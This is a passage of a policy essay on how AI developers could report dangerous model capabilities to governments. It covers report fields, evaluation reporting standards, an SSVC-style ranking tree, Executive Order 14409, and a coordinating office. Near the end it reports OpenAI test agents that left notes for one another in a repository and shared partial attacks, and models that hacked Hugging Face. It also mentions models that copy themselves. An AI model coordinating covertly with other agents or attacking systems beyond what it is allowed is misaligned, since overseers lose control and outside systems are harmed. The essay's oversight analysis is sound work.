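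The last field covers the computing used for training: the amount, how long training took, the number and type of chips, how they were connected, where they were, and who ran them. Officials can use this information to estimate how many other developers could soon build a similar model and to identify which data centres hold something worth stealing.

The list has no field for the date of the discovery, the people who already have access to the model, or the planned release date. A coordinator would need all three to work out how much lead time remains. An estimate of what the capability costs to use would also help, since an attack that costs $50 to prepare is available to many more people than one that costs $500,000.

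O'Brien and colleagues also want penalties for missing or inaccurate reports, and some way of checking what developers report. One simple way to check the reported computing figure is to multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, which gives the most operations the run could have used. If a developer reports more than that, or only a tiny fraction of it, officials have a reason to ask questions.

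### Why the recipe stays out

O'Brien and colleagues would exclude from the report the model's architecture (the design of its network), its training data, its training techniques, and the techniques for fine-tuning (further training to adapt a model to particular tasks). These are a developer's most valuable secrets, and a thief would need them to build a competing model, so an office that collected them from every leading developer would be a very attractive target. O'Brien and colleagues also say agencies should not gather insights into how to achieve a dangerous capability. Most defenders don't need any of this information. A water company, for example, repairs its software in the same way whatever data the model learned from.

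Without details of the architecture, training data and training method, analysts can't tell whether the developer trained the model for the dangerous task or the ability emerged from general training, in which case other developers' models may soon have it too. They can't rule out that the test questions were in the training data, which would make the score partly a measure of memory. They also can't check the reported training compute against the approximation 6 × N × D, because they don't know the number of parameters (N) or training tokens (D). If the result depended on a private training method, the compute figure may make the model look easier to copy than it is.

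A developer could answer most of these questions in one sentence each without revealing how it achieved the result. It could say whether it trained the model for the task, what it did to keep test material out of the training data, and whether the result depended on unpublished methods.

### Two earlier proposals, with different readers

The two proposals behind the list treat secrets differently. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), would disclose the architecture, data and training methods only to governments. *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, by Mulani and Whittlestone, describes a voluntary pilot designed for the British government in 2023, based on "training run reports" on a model's abilities and computing.

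| | O’Brien and colleagues | Kolt and colleagues | Mulani and Whittlestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to report | After someone finds a capability | Left open: set dates, or a threshold of ability or risk | Before, during and after training, ideally a month before training and a month before release |
| Who sees the test results | The coordinator, then defenders | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | One small government team |
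| Architecture, data and training methods | Left out | Governments only | Not requested |
| Computing used | Included | Governments only | Included |
| Main protection for secrets | Officials never collect the most valuable ones | Each group of readers gets different parts | Few readers, and agreed rules for passing information on |

Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, ask for more than the other two. Their sample list for cybersecurity includes the software components used in a training run and any known flaws in them, break-ins at the developer, and evidence that a model can write malware, break encryption or copy itself. For biology, they ask how much a model adds to existing methods that don't use AI. Every capability report should include this comparison, because a model that only repeats textbook material gives an attacker little help.

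Kolt and colleagues propose a principle of reciprocity, under which a developer receives other developers' safety information only if it contributes its own. This rewards participation, but competitors also learn that a dangerous ability is within reach, which may encourage some of them to look for it. They suggest that developers could show the most dangerous findings to only some parts of government, and that reports to other companies could omit the developer's name. They concede that readers may guess the name from the tests, which seems likely with so few leading developers. Secrets are also hard to separate from safety information. For example, a developer's decision to leave papers on dangerous biology out of the training data is a fact about the data, but Kolt and colleagues list it as a safeguard to share with competitors.

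The strength of the British proposal is its timing. Officials would receive a first report before a model existed and fuller versions as training went on, so nobody would have to decide whether a finding was alarming enough to report. Three people would run the scheme. Three companies had just promised the government early access to their models, but Mulani and Whittlestone explain that access could not replace the reports because the government lacked the skill to run some of the tests, using a model does not reveal facts such as its computing needs, and reports can arrive before training ends. They also suggest assurances about how officials could use the information, so that reporting does not discourage companies from testing.

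O'Brien and colleagues' shorter list is the better starting point for an urgent notice, because many people may need to read the notice quickly. If a particular decision depended on training details, a few officials with good security could ask for them later.

### Why a bare score misleads

Officials can easily misread test results, even if every number is correct. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on its o3 model. In one test, made by SecureBio, a model must find what went wrong in a virology experiment. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from several. o3 scored 59%, the same as the earlier model o1, so a reader would conclude that nothing had changed. SecureBio later gave both models its recommended version, in which they must identify every correct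 answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and could not show the difference between the models.

A report should also compare the model's scores with people's. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three. Reed and colleagues point out a flaw in this comparison, which is that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

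Elicitation is the effort that testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a model's full ability. Better elicitation can change a result more than switching to a new model does. A model that only reads a program's code will find fewer flaws than the same model with a debugger and permission to run the program. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives three possible explanations for a low score: the model lacks the ability, the testers failed to bring it out, or the model's safeguards blocked it. Only the first is reassuring. Some developers have published results only for models with their safeguards switched on, and those results reveal little about what someone who stole the weights could do.

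The number of attempts matters as well. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50. Its single-attempt score therefore understates the danger if an attacker can practise on a private copy of the software. The score is a better guide if every failed attempt would set off an alarm.

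The same arithmetic shows why a model that fails a test may still be able to do the task. Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at something. At the usual 95% confidence level, its success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14% per attempt. A model with that success rate would succeed at least once in 20 new attempts 95% of the time. Testers would need about 300 straight failures to bring the upper limit down to 1%, and that limit would hold only for the prompts and tools they had used. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) treats the absence of a worrying capability as a claim made "under a stated evaluation regime". An official should read "the model cannot do this" as meaning only that it did not do it with the tools and number of attempts tested.

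### How well developers report their tests

STREAM turns these concerns into a checklist of 28 criteria, or 23 when alternatives count once. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and modelled the checklist partly on clinical trial reporting rules. The criteria cover what danger a test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how they elicited the model's abilities, how much the results varied between runs, how people performed, and how the developer reached its conclusion.

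The criteria on conclusions would be especially useful to a government. A developer should say what evidence would prove its conclusions wrong, how long its staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed about them. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body such as a government testing institute and print that body's statement in the report.

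Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report met the other seven even in part. None included a sample question, a complete description of the elicitation, or specific conditions that would disprove its conclusions. Results for individual tests were worse. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria on one test and 8 of 22 on another. The best result for Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and the best for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 5 of 19.

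All three graders had helped write STREAM, although they sent their grades to the companies for comment before publishing. The companies couldn't have followed the standard, because their reports predate it. But the graders chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, which makes the missing elicitation details more worrying. Without those details, a reader can't tell whether a model lacks a capability or the test was too weak to reveal it. A confidential report could include some of what companies prefer not to publish, such as sample questions.

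STREAM version 1 covers only question-and-answer tests in chemistry and biology, though McCaslin and colleagues think it would be fairly easy to extend to cybersecurity. STREAM grades only the description of a test, so a weak test could score highly if the developer describes it fully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as evidence of good testing.

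### What withheld evidence can change

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much can depend on what a developer withholds. The company published one version and showed a fuller one to METR. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than double. In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under double, but it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. Both versions could be accurate, but an official would prepare differently after reading the private one.

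METR's staff used the private version for their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review in May, which also used non-public material, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

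Outside review doesn't solve the problem if the reviewer can't publish its reasons. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed another part of the August report for METR, using only the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers couldn't check much of the reasoning.

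In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to this kind of reliance on private judgment. Cotra argues that it is too early to expect auditors to verify companies' claims about risk, because companies do not make standardised claims that outsiders can verify or falsify. The argument is strong for evidence on whether humans might lose control of AI, where the science is young and needs many critics. It is weaker for a list of unrepaired software flaws, which should stay private until the software's makers have fixed them.

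METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a short statement near the top on whether the companies withheld anything important to the conclusions. A coordinator that passes on a shortened capability report could attach a similar statement as a partial remedy, so that the defender would know whether to ask for more.

### Reporting how far AI builds the next model

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to tell the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). None of the three lists above includes this. A capability report should include it because a developer whose models speed up its research may reach the next dangerous capability sooner than officials expect.

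Deciding what to ask for is the hard part. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa recounts that most of the METR team judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The two figures measure different things, since a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for a training run. If a form asked only "How much does AI speed up your work?", a respondent could truthfully give either figure.

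A developer can more easily report facts about how it uses AI than how much AI speeds up its work. It could say which parts of the work AI does, how much of it people check, and when most employees gained access to each new model. Brinsa considers the access date one of the most useful details in METR's assessment because it reveals progress that isn't visible from product launches.

### An invented report, written twice

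The company, the model and all the numbers in this example are invented. Larkfield AI finds that its unreleased model, L4, is good at discovering and exploiting software flaws. A poor report might read:

> Larkfield's new L4 model performs better at cybersecurity. It solved 38% of the tasks in our internal test, which is below expert level, and could not take over a simulated company network. We have robust safeguards in place. We trained L4 on a large cluster of modern chips and consider the overall risk moderate.

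A better report on the same model would fit on one page:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and model | Larkfield AI, with an address and a 24-hour telephone number; L4, version saved on 2 May |
| Dates and access | Found on 8 May; 120 employees have had access since 4 May; public release planned for 20 July |
| Sensitivity | Summary for government and infrastructure operators; names of affected programs for the coordinator and the programs' makers only |
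| Finding | Given a program's source code, L4 can find a flaw and write a working attack, often where professionals fail |
| Main test | 60 open-source programs, each with a flaw that became public after L4's training data ended; safeguards off, debugger allowed, no internet |
| Results | One attempt: 33 of 60 (55%; 95% interval 42% to 67%). Up to ten attempts: 48 of 60 (80%; 68% to 88%). One attempt with safeguards on and no debugger: 23 of 60 (38%; 27% to 51%). Cost: about $40 per attempt |
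| Comparisons | Professionals with two days per program: 9 of 20 programs chosen at random; L4 in up to ten attempts: 16 of the same 20. Previous model, L3, in up to ten attempts: 18 of 60 |
| Failed test | 0 of 20 attempts to take over a simulated water company's network; consistent with a success rate of up to 14% per attempt |
| Safeguards | A filter stopped 940 of 1,000 test requests for attacks, but is off for the 120 employees; Larkfield can cut all access within 15 minutes |
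| Computing | 7 × 10^25 operations; 90 days on 20,000 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second; one rented data centre in Ohio |
| AI's part in development | L3 wrote most of the training code and staff reviewed it; speed-up not measured |
| What would change the conclusion | An outside team repeats the ten-attempt test and L4 succeeds on fewer than 30 programs |
| Withheld | Architecture, training data and methods; Larkfield did not train L4 specifically to attack software |

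Larkfield's only evidence that L4 was "unable" to take over the network was 20 failed attempts, which don't prove it. The 38% is a real result and is below the professionals' 45%, but Larkfield got it with the safeguards on, no debugger and only one attempt. An attacker with stolen weights would remove the safeguards and provide a debugger, and could make ten attempts on a program for about $400.

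Officials can also check the second report's figures. At top speed, 20,000 chips could perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, so the reported total means they ran at 45% of capacity, which is normal for a large training run. The total is below California's threshold of 10^26, so L4 would not count as a frontier model there despite its results. The report's main weakness is its comparison with people, because with only 20 programs, the professionals' true success rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 66%. An agency that wanted to rely on the comparison should ask for a larger sample.

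## Agreeing in advance how to rank a capability and when to act

From Larkfield's fuller report, officials could learn what L4 can do, but not whether to file the report or telephone the White House that night. Two sensible officials might choose differently and lose days arguing about it. O’Brien and colleagues want developers and agencies to settle two things before such a report arrives:

- a common language, so that reports from different companies contain the same essential facts in the same terms;
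- thresholds for escalation, so that company staff know what to report, and officials know when to take a report to senior officials or the National Security Council.

A list of fields provides part of the common language, but companies could still mean different things by "high" in the same field. O'Brien and colleagues would use one standard to set out both how to rank a capability and when to act. At a minimum, it would name the attributes of a capability that matter for a decision, the values each attribute can take, and the level of risk at which each possible action becomes due. They base the idea on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method for ranking software flaws.

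### How SSVC ranks a software flaw

Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC, developed SSVC, and CISA adapted it for governments and operators of critical infrastructure. SSVC is a decision tree in which an analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, each with two or three permitted answers, and the combination of answers determines one recommended action. The guide from CISA (2022) has five questions.

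| Question | Permitted answers |
|---|---|
| Exploitation: have attackers used the flaw? | None; public proof of concept (a known way to exploit it); active |
| Automatable: can attackers automate every step from finding targets to breaking in? | No; yes |
| Technical impact: how much control of the software do they gain? | Partial; total |
| Mission prevalence: how far do essential services depend on the software? | Minimal; support; essential |
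| Public well-being: what could happen to people? | Minimal; material (such as injuries); irreversible (such as multiple deaths) |

The analyst merges the last two answers into a single level of low, medium or high, which leaves 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 combinations. Each leads to one of four outcomes:

- **Track** (18 combinations): take no action now, and repair the flaw on the usual update schedule.
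- **Track\*** (4): keep to the usual schedule but watch the flaw more closely.
- **Attend** (10): involve supervisors and repair the flaw sooner than usual.
- **Act** (4): involve the organisation's leaders, agree on a response and repair the flaw as soon as possible.

Suppose a flaw gives an attacker total control of software essential to a hospital, but attackers can't exploit it automatically. The outcome is Track\* if nobody has exploited the flaw, and Act once there is reliable evidence that someone has.

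In CISA's tree, all four combinations that lead to Act require active exploitation. This makes sense for software, where attackers only ever exploit 2% to 7% of flaws, according to *Prompting the Priorities* (2025). But a capability report arrives before anyone has misused the capability, so it could never rank higher than Attend, however many people might die. An AI version of the tree therefore needs a first question that doesn't depend on whether misuse has already happened.

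It also needs an "unknown" answer, which CISA leaves out. CISA's analysts instead choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, and the guide warns that this requires reliable historical evidence. Analysts can learn from many thousands of past software flaws but very few past AI capabilities. One workable rule would be to treat "unknown" as the worse answer until a test settles the question, and to set a deadline for that test.

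### Why not use a score out of ten?

The usual alternative is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw on a scale up to 10. O'Brien and colleagues reject it as a model because the scoring is subjective and too narrowly focused on technical severity. A flaw can score highly even if hardly anyone uses the software.

SSVC's designers, Spring, Householder and colleagues (2021), make the fuller case for decision trees over scores in *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*. A score doesn't tell anyone what to do, so organisations have to set thresholds, and the scores are too imprecise for that. CVSS aims to be accurate to within half a point, and "critical" starts at 9.0. Spring and colleagues calculate that a flaw with a score of 8.9 has about a 40% chance of really being critical. They also cite research in which high scores failed to predict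 which flaws attackers would commonly exploit. With a decision tree, an official who disagrees with the outcome can find and dispute the answer that led to it.

SSVC also allows for organisations with different jobs. A software maker deciding how urgently to write a fix uses a different tree from a hospital deciding when to install it. CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* encourages organisations to choose their own outcomes but discourages them from changing the definitions. The same approach to AI would let a health department respond at a lower level of harm than the National Security Council, while both used the same definition of "high".

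Getting people to mean the same thing is difficult, though. Spring and colleagues had six analysts each rate nine flaws, and measured their agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of pairs of analysts who gave the same answer, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. The score is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement was 0.807 on whether attackers had exploited a flaw and 0.679 on its technical impact, but only 0.146 on the harm to an organisation's mission and 0.122 on the harm to people's safety. Agreement on the final recommendation was also low, at 0.226 for software makers and 0.295 for users.

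Agreement was a little harder to reach on the harm questions because they had five possible answers, while others had as few as two. But five of the six analysts had helped write SSVC, so other analysts might have agreed even less. Spring and colleagues revised the definitions afterwards but did not repeat the experiment. The pattern is still a warning for AI, because the analysts agreed about facts they could look up but disagreed about how bad the consequences would be, and the ranking of an unused capability depends mostly on consequences.

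### A small tree for AI capabilities

The tree and cases that follow are invented. The tree has three questions:

- **Timing:** will hostile actors probably have the ability before defenders are ready for it?
- **Skill:** does misusing it still take an expert, or could a novice do it?
- **Harm:** how many people could one successful misuse kill?

The ranking replaces CISA's question about exploitation with one about timing, which is whether the lead time is long enough to prepare a defence. The answer depends on the defence, because six months is plenty for repairing one program but far too little for developing a vaccine.

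| Hostile actors first? | Skill needed | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Expert | Track | Track | Track\* |
| No | Novice | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Yes | Expert | Track | Track\* | Attend |
| Yes | Novice | Track\* | Attend | Act |

Under Track, the coordinator files the report and returns to it when the developer next tests the model. Track\* adds a monthly review. Under Attend, the lead agency calls its defenders together within a week, and under Act, the coordinator informs the National Security Council within 24 hours.

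Suppose that Larkfield's L4 finds an unknown flaw in software that hospitals use to dispense drugs. Larkfield plans to release L4 in ten weeks, and the hospitals need four months to install a fix, so hostile actors would be able to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. L4 writes the attack itself, so a novice could carry it out. Officials estimate that a successful attack could kill about 40 patients.

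The second case is a model from another company, Tessaly, that helps a trained virologist make a virus spread more easily. Tessaly has no plans to release it, but its rivals are about 12 months behind. Firms that make DNA to order need 18 months to improve their screening, so hostile actors would again have the capability before the defenses were ready. Misuse requires an expert and could kill about 20,000 people.

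O'Brien and colleagues warn that one official might take "high" to mean about 10 deaths and another 1,000 or more. Suppose the first official rates harm as medium from one death and high from 10, while the second rates it as medium from 10 and high from 1,000.

| Meaning of "high" harm | L4 and the hospitals | Tessaly's virus model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths if the attack succeeds | Act | Attend |
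| 1,000 deaths if the attack succeeds | Attend | Attend |
| 1,000 expected deaths in the next year | Track\* | Track\* |

The two officials agree on every fact about L4, but one alerts the National Security Council within a day and the other leaves the matter to a working group. The first official also oddly ranks the hospital flaw above a virus that could kill 500 times as many people, because all harms of 10 or more deaths count as the same level. CISA's scale has the same problem, since its top level starts at "multiple fatalities" and has no number. A fourth level for 1,000 deaths or more, leading to Act whenever hostile actors are likely to get there first, would correct the order. It would also fit the advice of O'Brien and colleagues to escalate severe and pressing threats of hundreds or thousands of deaths to the president and the council.

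The last row of the table comes from a less obvious disagreement, over whether to count the deaths if an attack succeeds or the expected deaths, which are that number multiplied by the probability of a successful attack. If officials put the chance of a successful hospital attack in the next year at 5%, they expect 0.05 × 40 = 2 deaths. A 1% chance for the virus gives 0.01 × 20,000 = 200. On the second official's scale those are low and medium harm, so both reports drop to Track\*. O'Brien and colleagues phrase their example in expected deaths, but in a tree like this one it is better to count deaths if the attack succeeds. The questions about timing and skill already measure how likely misuse is, and multiplying by a probability would count it twice.

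The standard therefore has to define its terms with numbers. California's SB 53 uses a figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, which would be one starting point since legislators have already accepted it.

Two known weaknesses of SSVC look manageable here. *Prompting the Priorities* points out that sorting by hand is slow for organisations with thousands of flaws, but O'Brien and colleagues expect only 100 to 1,000 capability reports a year, or at most about four each working day. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), which tried SSVC on attacks against language models, warns that it may work less well where roles overlap. AI developers have overlapping roles and a commercial reason to pick the milder answer. To counter this, the coordinator could answer the SSVC questions independently of the developer, then ask the developer about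 any differences.

### Who could write the standard

O'Brien and colleagues' first choice is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the AI testing centre CAISI (since renamed CAISSI). NIST isn't a regulator, so companies may speak to it more freely, and its testing centre has relevant experience. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service. The centre has also published comparisons of American and Chinese models. These agreements settle who may examine a model, but not how alarming a result has to be before someone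 acts on it. In June the White House issued a directive that "defangs" the centre, according to a Gizmodo headline, so its authority to lead such an effort is less certain than it was.

The Frontier Model Forum could gather the main developers quickly. Its members' information-sharing agreement already covers "capabilities of concern", so they have some practice deciding what to share. But those members would have to report, so they would have an interest in setting the thresholds high.

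The Software Engineering Institute has produced the most directly useful work, SSVC, with public definitions, sample decision trees and advice on adapting them. It doesn't depend on money from AI developers because it is a federally funded research centre whose government contract restricts outside work. It would need help from specialists in biology and AI testing. O'Brien and colleagues also mention MITRE, a non-profit that runs federal research centres.

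International bodies could help ensure that a "high" rating means the same thing in Washington and London. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and others committed to work together on thresholds for severe AI risks. Britain's AISI has released software for running safety tests and measured how quickly open models catch up. Many governments take a long time to agree, though, and a national standard could start sooner and give other countries a draft to work from.

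The Software Engineering Institute looks like the best drafter and NIST the best convenor, but neither produced the threshold that the US government set in 2026.

### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA 60 days to produce a test and a procedure, in consultation with NIST and White House officials (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

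The test is a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others. The agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

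The procedure is a voluntary framework with three parts. A developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and disclosure;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

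The section adds that nothing in it authorises a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

The order sets a maximum of 30 days, and the period ends when the trusted partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. News reports often describe the 30 days slightly differently, as a review before public release.

The order improves on computing-power thresholds because the NSA can designate a model based on what it can do, whatever its size. But it provides only a small part of what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. Its only cut-off is for hacking ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not qualify if it were poor at hacking. The order also doesn't rank models above the cut-off. Designation leads to an offer of access, but section 3 doesn't set out when the National Security Council should be told about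 a model or which agency should respond. A separate section sets up a clearinghouse for the software flaws that such models find. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss dangers if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if the review is too short.

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, and on 4 August officials went through the final version with a group of companies at the White House. The administration did not publish it, so outsiders know about it only from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings.

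Axios' *Scoop* gives the most detailed account of the framework, which defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Several officials take part, and no single office runs the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

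Each of these points affects early warning. Because "state-of-the-art" depends on how a model compares with its rivals, a model could qualify in August and be overtaken by December while remaining just as dangerous. The preference for nearly finished models gives up much of the lead time. The limits on employees' access could be a gain. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reads them as a possible restriction on companies using their own unreleased models, which many earlier proposals did not address.

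The exclusion of open models is harder to defend. According to Axios, the framework explicitly says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so restrictions after release would be unrealistic, but for the same reason a check before release would be most useful for an open model. Nolan notes that the exclusion leaves out the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme would have had little influence over Chinese developers anyway, but it could have covered American ones.

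### How much of the standard should be secret?

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Published tasks could end up in training data and spoil the test. Tasks that resemble real attacks on American systems could also show an adversary those systems' weak points and which methods US agencies know about. A developer that knew the exact cut-off might train or test its model to score just below it.

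These reasons apply much less to the procedure. A White House official told Axios that the framework was not classified, but that the administration didn't have to "broadcast" it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details, which left other developers, researchers and allied governments without them. A small company outside the framework can't tell whether its new model qualifies. An official in California who receives a summary of internal risks can't check whether it describes something the NSA would consider serious. An independent tester who finds an alarming ability has the same difficulty.

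In September, 28 organisations from the left and right, including Public Citizen and Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accept that the government may have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warn that a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies, and say Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules. Elsewhere, Americans for Responsible Innovation compares AI oversight to banking, where outside auditors have to understand how regulators define a violation.

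Some critics suspect that the secrecy hides a scheme that is compulsory in practice. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed the letter, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The order says it isn't one, but outsiders can't check how voluntary the scheme is in practice without seeing its terms. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued in September to enforce a freedom-of-information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

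Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The NSA's director helps both set the threshold and decide which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the process can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, including the Software Engineering Institute, assess the evaluations independently. Their staff could work with classified material, and cleared officials would keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners, which currently have no public definition. Even a one-week review would take up almost a quarter of a 30-day window, but the centres already have secure facilities and suitable staff.

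It would be better to publish part of the standard and keep the rest secret. Only independent reviewers with clearance should see the test tasks and exact scores. The government should publish the categories, the meaning of each level of harm, the time limits, the actions that follow and the criteria for partners. CISA already publishes its full table of 36 combinations for ranking software flaws. The table is of little use to attackers because it shows how CISA will rank a serious flaw but not where to find one.

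### If the categories turn out to be wrong

A standard written early may put capabilities in the wrong categories, and there is already evidence of this. The 2023 order's computing threshold missed most of the models Anthropic released in 2026. The 2026 order covers individual models, although Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) had pointed out in May that a system's abilities also depend on its computing power and its scaffolding (the software that connects a model to tools and manages its work). The letter recommended reviewing developers rather than individual models. Before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, agents in the company's tests had been leaving notes for one another in a software repository, and came to share partial attacks and divide up the work, according to Nolan's account of a talk by OpenAI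 researchers. A form that treated each model as working alone could have missed this cooperation, which was the most important fact.

Such mistakes are a reason to make a standard easy to change, and SSVC's history suggests how. Its designers started with about 12 possible questions and dropped most of them after informal trials. One of the remaining questions, about a product's value to its maker, scored only 0.257 for agreement in the pilot, so they replaced it. They made about ten changes in all after that test, and later added a tree for coordinators. They learned which questions failed only because analysts had tried to use them, so waiting for the right categories would have delayed that discovery.

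Questions about timing, skill and harm apply to almost any capability, while a list of technologies goes out of date whenever someone invents a new one. Officials could have used the hypothetical decision tree above to rank the cooperating agents without a category for "cooperation between agents", provided that the report described the whole system and not just one model. A standard still needs categories such as "cyber" and "biological" to decide which agency gets a report, and it should name a default recipient for reports that fit none of them.

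Choosing the wrong categories is most dangerous when they are hard to change. Congress could require developers to follow a ranking standard but keep its details out of the statute, and have NIST revise it every six months and after any serious surprise. Developers and outside testers would need to see the categories, since they are likely to be the first to find a capability that doesn't fit any of them.

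## The office that receives reports and the protection it gives

Ranking rules are of little use until an office applies them to reports, and O'Brien and colleagues give that job to the coordinator. The coordinator must also persuade people to report, which may be harder because a company or employee who reports a dangerous capability takes legal and commercial risks and gets little in return.

### What the coordinator does with a report

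O'Brien and colleagues describe the coordinator's work in general terms. It keeps up relationships with finders and defenders, gives them secure and legally protected ways to communicate, sorts the reports and passes them on. For Larkfield's invented report on L4, the work might go like this:

1. Receive. Larkfield fills in a standard online form, modelled on the one CISA uses for cyber threats. The office confirms receipt and notes the time.
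2. Authenticate. Staff check that the report really came from Larkfield. Known developers, testers and specialists could have an electronic signature that marks their reports as high priority.
3. Classify. Staff confirm that this is a cyber finding, since a mislabelled biology result would go to the wrong agency. They also decide who may read each part.
4. Rank. Staff apply the agreed questions about timing, skill and harm.
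5. Forward. The report goes to the lead agency for cyber threats and its whole working group at once, so nobody has to decide case by case whom to tell.
6. Follow up. Staff put the agencies' questions to Larkfield, record who has taken on which task, and reopen the file when L4 changes.

Authentication only establishes who sent the report. The lead agency still has to find out whether L4 can do what Larkfield reports, probably by repeating the tests.

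The office could classify reports with existing markings. Security teams already use the Traffic Light Protocol for warnings, and it leaves recipients some discretion about passing information on. Protected Critical Infrastructure Information is stricter, because officials can't release it to the public and mostly can't share it outside government. Larkfield's summary for hospitals could carry a Traffic Light marking, while its list of vulnerable programs could carry the stricter one.

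Some reports will have no obvious recipient, such as one about a model that can copy itself to new machines. O'Brien and colleagues would have the coordinator keep these reports and organise the defence itself until someone better suited can take over, which is a lot of work for a small office. They also point out that there is no clear way to resolve disagreements between a developer and its contracted tester about how serious a finding is. The coordinator could at least send both opinions to the lead agency instead of waiting for the two to agree.

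### One office or several?

The simplest argument for a single office is that finders would know whom to tell. An academic who gets a model to produce a dangerous virus design may never have dealt with a federal agency, and may publish the result if they can't find the right official. A developer would deal mainly with one office and learn one form, on top of its existing obligations to state and European offices. The office could also notice if three companies reported similar small improvements in the same month, whereas three separate agencies might each see one report and consider it minor.

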